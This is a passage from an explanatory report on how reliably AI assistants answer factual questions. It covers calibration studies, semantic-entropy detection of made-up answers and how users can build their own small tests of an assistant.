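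The assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk comes from. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 47% for the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing. Search therefore partly reverses the pattern seen when models answer from memory. It makes a particular fact easy to get right if many pages agree on it, but general questions remain difficult if answering them requires weighing opinions or combining conflicting reports.

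An answer can have a significant problem without containing a false statement, and the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. The refusal rate, which is less open to dispute, was only 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

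For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the earlier study to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study by Suzgun and colleagues is newer but can't serve as a repeat, because it scored short factual answers, not sourcing, context or balance.

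### Few pages and similar names

Search helps most with rare subjects, provided a suitable page exists. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on working out which person, place or thing a name refers to, with and without a search of Wikipedia. For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, search improved results by 3.8% on the full set and by 18.8% on subjects with sparse entries in Wikidata. Someone asking about a minor river may therefore benefit from search much more than someone with an ordinary question.

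The search still often failed to find the right entry, which caused 72% of the best system's remaining errors. The study also found that sparse Wikidata entries and few Wikipedia language editions lowered performance more than low page views did. Tests that measure obscurity by page views may therefore underestimate how difficult the rarest subjects are.

Some search programs share language models' weakness with rare names. A keyword search looks for the words in the question, while a dense retriever turns the question and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It learns to do this from training text, so it learns less about names that rarely appear there. *RPDR* (2026) reports that dense retrievers tend to match the common part of such a name, like "John", and miss the part that identifies the person.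 *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that dense retrievers do much worse than BM25, a standard keyword method, on simple questions about named things.

Commercial search engines combine several methods, so these results don't show how often ChatGPT or Gemini would miss the engineer's obituary. They do suggest that adding his employer, his county or one of his bridges to the question would help, because it gives the search more to match than a common name.

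### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Extra reasoning can't recover an engineer's birthday that the model never learned. It could help the model narrow down the decade from other facts or detect that it has no basis for an answer, but it could also produce a convincing argument for a guess.

The evidence on recall is mixed. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% at its high setting to 78% and 79% at the two settings above it. The share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%, so the model recalled slightly more but was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. In September, GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at its high setting and 43 at the next one up. For rare subjects, *Think Before You Link* found that reasoning without search had no significant effect.

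Results conflict more sharply on whether longer reasoning makes models abstain more. It made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to explain PhantomBench's invented terms. But Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate came from its medium reasoning setting. The three lowest rates Artificial Analysis reported went up to 8%, and none came from a higher Carbon setting. If Artificial Analysis ranked those settings too, Carbon guessed more when it reasoned for longer.

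Reasoning seems more useful when a model can also search, because the model can compare pages and try another query. In *Think Before You Link*, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and search matched a model twice its size that had search but didn't reason first, and beat it by 5% to 7% on rare subjects. However, in *Retrieved but Not Read*, Gemma 4 31B opened pages more often with reasoning but was less accurate (89.6%, compared with 92.0% without reasoning), and its citations contradicted its answers slightly more often.

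## Can the system or its user tell which answers are unreliable?

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, still gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Such errors would do less harm if the model flagged them, or if people could spot them without already knowing the answer.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can ask a chatbot to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared these percentages with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The questions ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles for law-school applicants. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

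In one of the tests, LifeEval, models were overconfident when the question was hardest and underconfident when it was easiest. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true chance, and narrowing the margin makes the question harder without changing its subject. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the estimate was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

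Models state lower confidence on harder questions, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy does. People make the same mistake, overrating themselves on hard questions and underrating themselves on easy ones. If models also do this when recalling facts from memory, the confidence percentages they give will be most misleading on obscure subjects, where people most need them.

In LifeEval, models that reason before answering were much better than other models at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Both groups guessed ages about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was in assessing their guesses.

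*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Others had answers that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

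| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than someone who guesses at random and says so. Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, although it was among Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

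The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question and still shared the best score. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its score and Claude's are the same to three decimal places.

Smaller models often give confidence percentages that are almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

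A well-calibrated percentage helps only if the model or its user acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. A chatbot might say it is 30% confident in its date for the railway engineer when asked, but a person who doesn't ask will see only the date.

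### Asking the same question ten times

Repeated answers can reveal uncertainty that a model doesn't state. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot ten times, in separate conversations, when Isambard Kingdom Brunel was born, and then does the same for the minor engineer. The results might look like this:

| Person | Ten answers |
|---|---|
| Brunel | 1806 ten times |
| Minor engineer | 1821 three times; 1819 and 1824 twice each; 1817, 1828 and 1831 once each |

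The model has no firm date for the engineer, so the years scatter.

Semantic entropy turns this scatter into a number. It sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. For Brunel there is one group with a share of 1, so H is 0. For the engineer the shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is about 1.70. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. Dividing by this maximum, as *HalluScan* (2026) does, puts the engineer at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

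Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If the ten replies about Brunel gave the same answer in ten different sentences, scoring them by exact wording would give 2.30 and wrongly suggest that the model was guessing.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. This rule can be too strict. When a model gave the launch of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the two dates as different answers and raised a false alarm.

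The test measured how well semantic entropy ranks answers. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, a perfect method would always give the wrong one the higher entropy, scoring 1, and a useless method would do so half the time, scoring 0.5. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignores meaning. It still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round. The models tested are now several generations old.

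The same researchers also tried the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, because repeated versions of a whole biography may differ only in what they cover, such as the person's family in one and their career in the next. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then asked GPT-4 those questions three more times. Variation in the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

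This sampling is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a version that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. An individual can do a rough check by repeating an important question in a few new chats.

### When a wrong answer stays the same

Agreement across attempts shows that a model strongly tends to give an answer, but it may do so for reasons other than the answer being true. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that change from one attempt to the next, and they say it doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. GPT-5 mini's repeated wrong verdicts on business hypotheses were consistent errors.

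Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, investigated where some consistent errors come from. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may state that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The model has learned a real association between Obama and Chicago but uses it to answer the wrong question.

The researchers gave two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as associated, meaning the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about that person. They classed all other errors as unassociated.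 The table shows the results for Llama, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Llama's answer | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

They then tested how well several signals separate each type of error from right answers. As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal in Llama | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
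|---|---|---|
| Internal activity just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Asking the same question repeatedly is a good way to expose a date that the model made up from nothing, but a much worse way to expose an error that comes from a misleading association, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama. The probability of the answer doesn't help at all in detecting such errors. Inside the model, recalling a true fact and following a misleading association look much the same.

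This also makes it harder to train a model to abstain. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It declined about as many, 29.5%, of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to recognise missing information, but not false answers in general.

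These results limit the rule that familiar subjects are safe, but they don't overturn it. Llama's total error rate still fell from 95% for the least popular people to 48% for the most popular, and even among the most popular, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. However, when a model makes an error about a famous person, it is more likely to state the error confidently and repeat it when asked again, so a user who checks the answer that way may become more convinced of it.

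The shares depend on the threshold the researchers chose to separate the two types of error, and a lower one would have classed more errors as associated. The researchers also tested only short answers from small models. Larger models make fewer errors about famous people, but nobody has shown what share of their remaining errors is associated.

### How people generalise from one answer

Without a dependable signal from the system, people judge it from their own experience. Someone who sees a chatbot answer one question well forms an opinion about which other questions it can answer.

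In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this process. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

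For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For instance, a correct answer about a television comedy didn't affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. Wrong answers influenced them more than right ones. A model trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

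When people did generalise, they did so as they might about another person. After seeing a correct calculation in economics, they became more confident that the model would get basic arithmetic right. An economist who could do the first would almost certainly manage the second, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore serve people worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People might use the first only for arithmetic and always get right answers. If they trusted the second with all three subjects and used it equally often for each, a third of its answers would be wrong.

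They also measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight real models. GPT-4 matched best when errors and missed opportunities counted equally, scoring 0.569 out of 1. It matched worst when errors counted 99 times as much as missed opportunities, which suggests that a capable model may encourage too much trust where mistakes are serious. This second result is weak because the gap between GPT-4 and the best model was small (0.379 against 0.392), and because participants never used GPT-4 in the study, so their expectations were estimated with a statistical model of the survey answers. All eight models are now outdated.

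### Errors on easy questions

People might still cope with a system's errors if these were limited to questions that look hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named large cities near a given place, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers rated each question by how difficult people expected it to be, and asked it in 15 wordings.

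Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models still made errors on the easiest questions in nearly every task. GPT-4 came closest to an exception, answering the easier science questions almost perfectly. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

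Later models in each family also abstained less, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had not answered. The models abstained hardly any more often on harder questions. In the city questions, the harder ones were about obscure places, so the models did not reliably decline to answer where they had the least information.

In a second study, participants saw the models' answers and marked them as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they would have recognised as difficult. The models made few errors and participants missed few of them only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but checking a claim about the largest city near Altea requires a map and population figures.

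The models in this research could neither search nor reason at length before answering, so its error rates are out of date. Errors on easy questions have since become much rarer, but even the leading models still made some in Google DeepMind's test of such questions. As these errors become rarer, people have less reason to look for them.

### Longer explanations are more convincing

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use a model's explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 301 participants, most of whom had no specialist knowledge of the topics, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

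Given one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that readers didn't get from the models' ordinary explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference too small to matter.

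Participants did respond to expressions of doubt. When the researchers selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. Developers could use this finding, though internal confidence would still miss many of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe. The matched wording also didn't help participants choose better answers, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have the knowledge to replace it.

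These models are old too, but the weakness is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason to think they have improved. More recent research also suggests that people judge a model by more than its work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people completed three creative tasks with one of six GPT and Claude models. Some heard that their model was state of the art and others that it was entry-level. The description changed how they used the model and what they thought of it afterwards, but not how well they did the tasks.

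The consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4's help showed that professional training doesn't remove the problem. However, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 German-speaking users, found that participants often verified answers that were important for their work or private lives, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking.

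### From a good overview to an obscure date

A user might ask a chatbot how Victorian railways were built, get a clear answer that agrees with everything they already know, and then ask when a minor railway engineer was born. A historian who could write the overview would either know the date or admit to not knowing it. The date is harder for the model than the overview, because the overview draws on thousands of sources and the date on one, but the user may think it is easier because the answer is only a few words long.

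*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence that trust carries over in this way. Its 240 participants worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

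Participants carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If this relationship holds across the whole scale, two people whose estimates differ by 50 points after the first task would start the second 15 to 20 points apart, before either has seen the AI attempt it. Participants then corrected their estimates at only about half the rate the evidence justified.

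Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between unrelated tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Models that do well on one kind of task often do well on others, so some carry-over is reasonable. It becomes a mistake when the second task depends on something the first didn't test. An overview of Victorian railways is little evidence of whether the model has retained a date from a single obituary.

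No study seems to have directly tested whether a good overview makes people trust the next, more specific answer too much. A test could show half the participants an accurate overview and the other half an unrelated text, then ask both groups how likely the same invented date is to be right. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, seeing a model answer an easy question correctly did little to raise people's expectations for a much harder one. An overview might therefore have little effect on readers who realise that the date is harder for the model.

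People can also learn to trust a system with some tasks and not with others. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a small study, one participant used a model "without doubt" for syntax questions after repeatedly seeing it do well on them. Others gave it only tasks they thought it could handle. But a query with faulty syntax usually fails as soon as someone runs it, while a wrong birth date for an engineer can go unnoticed in a family history for years.

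## How can a person test a system on their own kind of work?

Before relying on an assistant, people can test it with questions whose answers they already know or can easily look up. A test of about fifty questions takes roughly an afternoon to write, ask and mark.

### Choosing the questions

The test questions should resemble what the person usually asks. They can go through their last month of chats, list the requests, and sort them by type of task (overview, recommendation or particular facts) and by how much the web is likely to contain about the subject. Four or five groups will usually be enough.

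Each group needs its own score because people tend to form a single opinion of a whole system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people read too much into failures on tasks that humans find easy, which can lead them to reject a useful tool. With separate scores, an absurd mistake counts as one mistake and affects only the score of the group where it happened.

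About eight questions per group are enough, but a test written from memory is likely to be too easy, because people mostly remember well-documented facts, which language models also tend to get right. Harder questions can come from material that few web pages repeat, such as parish registers and company minutes for a historian, or a hospital's own equipment manuals for a nurse. The person should write down each answer before asking, since a fluent reply can make a wrong date look familiar. For a recommendation, the written answer is a list of conditions, which might be that a book exists, covers the right county and is available in a nearby library.

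At least one series of questions should narrow from a field to a minor figure in it. A railway historian could start with an overview of how Victorian railways were built, then ask when each of these people was born, where they trained and what they built:

1. Isambard Kingdom Brunel
2. Robert Brereton, his chief assistant
3. The engineer of a local branch line
4. A contractor whom one local newspaper mentions

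The wording should stay the same for all four people, so that only the subject changes.

The test should also include a few plausible names of things that don't exist, as PhantomBench does on a large scale. For instance, a person could combine two real river names to make a "Teme and Windrush Junction Railway". Searching for the name first can help avoid using a real one. The question should assume the railway exists ("When did it open?"), because systems make up more answers that way than when asked whether it exists.

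### Asking and marking

Each question should go into a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, because other material in the conversation can change the answer. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models rated occupational tasks for how far AI agents could take them over. When the models rated the same tasks twice, one at a time, agreement between the two rounds was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.88 for Claude Haiku 5.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. When they rated 25 tasks together, agreement with the one-at-a-time ratings was 0.60 and 0.56. These ratings were judgements, and answers about facts may depend less on what else is in the conversation.

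The settings should match everyday use, including web search if the person normally has it on. It also helps to note the date, the model's name and the reasoning setting.

The person marks each reply as right, wrong or abstained. An answer counts as wrong if it contains even one error that the person would have had to correct. Repeating some questions two or three times can expose guesses, although a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. The repeats don't count as extra questions, because ten replies about one engineer reveal very little about how well the system answers questions about engineers in general.

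### A local historian's afternoon

Suppose a local historian writes a newsletter about her county's canals and railways. Her 40 chat requests from the past month fall into five groups. She writes eight questions for each group and eight more about invented names, then asks all 48 with web search off. The figures in this example are made up.

| What she asks for | Requests last month | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Decision |
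|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews of well-known subjects | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Use as it is |
| Overviews of local subjects | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Check the details |
| Books and archives to consult | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Check the details |
| Facts about well-known people and companies | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | Check the details |
| Facts about little-known people and companies | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Look elsewhere |
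| Invented names | 0 | – | 3 | 5 | Don't take an answer as proof that something existed |

Her decisions depend on the scores, how much trouble errors cause and how long checks take. The assistant did well on dates for famous people, but she prints those dates. If looking up a date takes a minute and correcting a printed mistake takes an hour, checking saves time whenever more than one answer in 60 is wrong. She reads overviews of well-known subjects only for background, so a small error there does little harm.

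The assistant gave as many wrong answers on local overviews as on little-known facts, but she treats the two differently. An overview of the canal company gives her names and events to look for in its minute books, which she would have read anyway. To check a minor engineer's birth date, she has to find his baptism record, which makes the assistant's answer unnecessary.

She then asks the eight questions about little-known subjects again with web search on. The assistant now gets five right instead of two, and none of its earlier right answers becomes wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence that search helps. If search made no difference and three answers changed by luck, all three would go from wrong to right one time in eight.

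In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth remembering. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall in a group, and the error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. They count a group as worth a warning if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three. Three of the historian's groups pass: local overviews (4/3, or 1.33), books and archives (3/5, or 0.6) and little-known facts (4/2, or 2). A short rule for each would cover 11 of her 12 errors on real subjects.

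Real errors may not fall into such clear groups, especially in better models. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required. Five skills reached the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%. GPT-4o made most of its errors on skills it usually handled well, so people can't use a simple rule to anticipate them.

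### What a few answers can show

If an assistant gets eight questions out of ten right, its true rate on such questions could be well above or below 80%. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 right answers out of 10, the interval is 0.717 ± 0.227, or about 49% to 94%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of questions increases.

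| Right answers | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

An assistant that gets every test question right may still make errors on other questions. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that it answers 30 questions without an error is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty right answers in a row therefore make an error rate much above 10% unlikely, but they don't rule out one of 8% or 9%. When an assistant answers 30 or more questions without an error, its highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

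The historian's eight overviews were all good, but the system's error rate on such overviews could still be as high as 31%. Much larger tests have also found low error rates on familiar concepts, which gives her more reason to trust the overviews. No comparable tests cover her county's canal company, so her own test matters more there.

Small tests are also unreliable for choosing between similar systems. If two assistants each answer 70% of such questions correctly, their scores on a ten-question test will differ by two or more correct answers about 46% of the time. But eight questions per group are enough to reveal a large gap, and the historian's decisions depend mostly on large gaps. If her assistant were equally reliable on well-known overviews and little-known facts, a difference as large as eight right against two would occur less than once in 100 tests.

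These calculations are valid only if the test questions are a fair sample of the person's requests. If someone tests the system on the strangest questions they can think of, it will score lower than it would on their everyday work, and adding more questions of that kind won't correct the error.

### One system, two error rates

The historian's test had the same number of questions in each group, but she doesn't make the same number of requests in each. On real subjects, 12 of the 40 test answers (30%) were wrong. Weighting each group by the number of requests she made last month lowers the error rate to 26%, or 10.5 wrong answers in 40.

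The difference can be much greater for other people. The table uses hypothetical error rates for one assistant and two users with different work.

| Type of request | Error rate | First user's requests | Second user's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews | 3% | 80% | 10% |
| Recommendations | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Obscure facts | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| All requests | | 7% wrong | 27% wrong |

The first total is 0.80 × 3 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 35, or 7.15%, and the second is 0.10 × 3 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.60 × 35, or 27.3%. A benchmark with equal numbers of all three types would give 19.3%, which is far too high for the first user and too low for the second. Both users could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether the assistant is reliable.

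Gans (2026) builds an economic model of this effect in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The main result is that an organisation loses more than a benchmark suggests exactly when it uses a system most for the tasks the system handles worst. The gap between a user's average error rate and the benchmark's is the sum of (w − b) × e over all tasks, where w is a task's share of the user's work, b is its share of the benchmark and e is its error rate. For the second user, the gap is 8 percentage points.

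A person's mix of tasks also determines which improvements would help them most. Halving the error rate on obscure facts would cut the second user's overall error rate from 27.3% to 16.8%, but the first user's only from 7.2% to 6.3%. The first user would gain more from better recommendations. Gans concludes that organisations may benefit from auditing their mix of tasks before they commit to a system, and that providers should report performance by type of task so that buyers can reweight the results.

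An earlier version of Gans's model, from January 2026, estimates the value of knowing where an AI system is reliable. A perfect answer is worth 1, not using the AI is worth 0, and an answer loses value as its expected squared error grows. A "blind" user can't tell good answers from bad, so they must use the AI for every task or for none. A "calibrated" user knows the expected error for each task and uses the AI only where it is low enough. When the blind user's average benefit is zero, the calibrated user still gains about 0.34 per task in the model.

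Someone with a table like the historian's is somewhere between these two users. She knows that little-known facts are risky as a group, but not which of them the assistant would get right. Gans also shows that even sophisticated users are slow to learn a system's reliability through experience when tasks differ in many ways. Sorting questions into five broad groups is therefore more realistic than making a separate rule for every kind of question.

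The model is theoretical and doesn't measure any actual assistant. The averages in the table also treat all errors as equally serious, so a nurse who asks about drug doses in 2% of her questions should give those questions much more than 2% of the weight.

### Profiles of what a model can do

Morris and colleagues recommend a more formal version of the same idea, called a "jaggedness profile". It is a chart with one bar per task, showing how far a model is above or below the human average. The profile is more useful to an individual than the researchers' single index of jaggedness, because two models with the same index can have opposite strengths.

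Test tasks can be chosen from a list of cognitive abilities, practical skills or actual uses of AI. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has only ten to twenty items, but good scores on them may not carry over to practical work. Practical skills, such as coding or writing, are easier for users to interpret, but a complete list would be unmanageable, since one European catalogue contains about 14,000 skills. A list of what people actually use AI for would suit policymakers, but it would always lag behind changes in use.

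The historian could build a small profile of her own by asking another member of her society her questions and marking the answers the same way, counting wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Morris and colleagues expect a model's benchmark profile to differ from the one its users experience, because users differ in what they ask for and how well they write prompts. They suggest that developers measure this difference and publish profiles in the documents released with their models. They concede that this information might confuse people.

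### Predicting success from what a task demands

A test covers only the kinds of task that somebody thought to include. ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels", aims to predict how a model will do on tasks nobody has tried. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study of errors on easy questions.

In the method described in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, researchers score each task from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and domain knowledge. They then run a model on many tasks and find, for each ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These 18 levels form the model's ability profile, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* calls a "fingerprint". The model is likely to fail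 when a task demands more of some ability than the model's level for that ability.

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that the team built the scales by analysing 16,000 examples from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were right about 88% of the time. That figure is hard to judge alone, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks. Microsoft reports that ADeLe also beat traditional prediction methods.

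A person can't run ADeLe in an afternoon, but can borrow its idea of asking what a request demands. Giving a minor engineer's birth date takes almost no reasoning but a lot of specialised knowledge. Recommending a laptop takes moderate knowledge and a lot of inference about the buyer. The ADeLe team found that success on knowledge-heavy tasks depends strongly on a model's size and training, while models built to reason improve most at logic, abstraction and social inference. A new reasoning model is therefore more likely to improve on the laptop advice than on the birth date.

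Models aren't good at predicting their own behaviour, so asking an assistant where it is weak is a poor substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of 0.04 between models' predictions and their measured behaviour when the models had only an abstract description of the test, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Given the same past results, another model predicted their behaviour better than they did. These predictions were about tendencies such as harmful actions by AI agents, and models may be better or worse at predicting which facts they know.

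A second AI system can roughly forecast how accurate a system will be. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gave Claude a system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions from a benchmark, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. The estimate was about as accurate as a score based on four to eight graded answers. But on benchmarks newer than Claude's training text, estimates made without sample questions ranked systems hardly better than their release dates did. Someone with an unusual kind of work would therefore need to supply sample questions, and could learn more by asking the assistant thirty of them.

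### When the results expire

Test results can become outdated after a single model release. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the average person on the visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, half a standard deviation above the human average. A newer model can also do worse. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave explanations for more of PhantomBench's made-up terms than its predecessor did.

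The same model can give different results under different settings. Turning search on or off changes where the answers come from, so results from one setting are weak evidence about the other. Hidden instructions can also change the results. In *The Delegation Divide*, the default software around the models included instructions describing them as coding agents with tools. This raised the average rating from 1.33 under a neutral setup to 1.64 on the same tasks. An assistant built into a word processor may also behave differently from the same model on its maker's website, so it is worth testing each separately.

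A retest can be shorter, with perhaps three questions from each group, but it should include some that the old model got right. If the historian repeats only the questions it got wrong, the score can't fall, and a lucky guess will look like progress. She should also retest the groups she marked "look elsewhere", because she has stopped asking about minor engineers and wouldn't otherwise notice an improvement. It's best not to paste the correct answers into the chat, since some assistants remember past conversations and some companies train on them.

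### Does testing improve people's decisions?

People adjust when they see a record of a system's errors, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

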